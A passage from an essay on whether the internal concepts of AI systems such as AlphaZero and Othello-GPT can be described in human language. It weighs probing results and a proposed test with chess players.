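Some researchers expect the problem to shrink as models improve and their concepts become more like ours. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that a system with superhuman abilities must know things that people don't, so the gap is more likely to widen. Others argue that we don't need new words because existing ones can always be combined into a longer description. The three researchers accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but say that it could be too long to be useful. Without the word "house", people could still describe houses, but they would find it hard to talk about houseboats and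 courthouses.

Several results support the optimistic view that features can be described in ordinary words. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although it was never trained on human games. Olah and colleagues say that units which puzzled them at first usually turned out to have a simple explanation. Othello-GPT's activations also turned out to have a simple explanation once Nanda described the discs as "mine" and "yours". When researchers can't name a feature, they may therefore just not have tried the right words.

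In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They interpret the decline as a drift towards alien representations. The later layers could also be storing the same concepts in a form that is harder to read, or discarding them once the network has nearly chosen a move.

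The grandmasters' results fit both views, because people can often learn from examples what they can't put into words. A more direct test would be to give strong players only a written description of one of AlphaZero's concepts and see whether they solve new puzzles as well as players who studied AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues taught by example because a poor description could have made a learnable concept look unlearnable.
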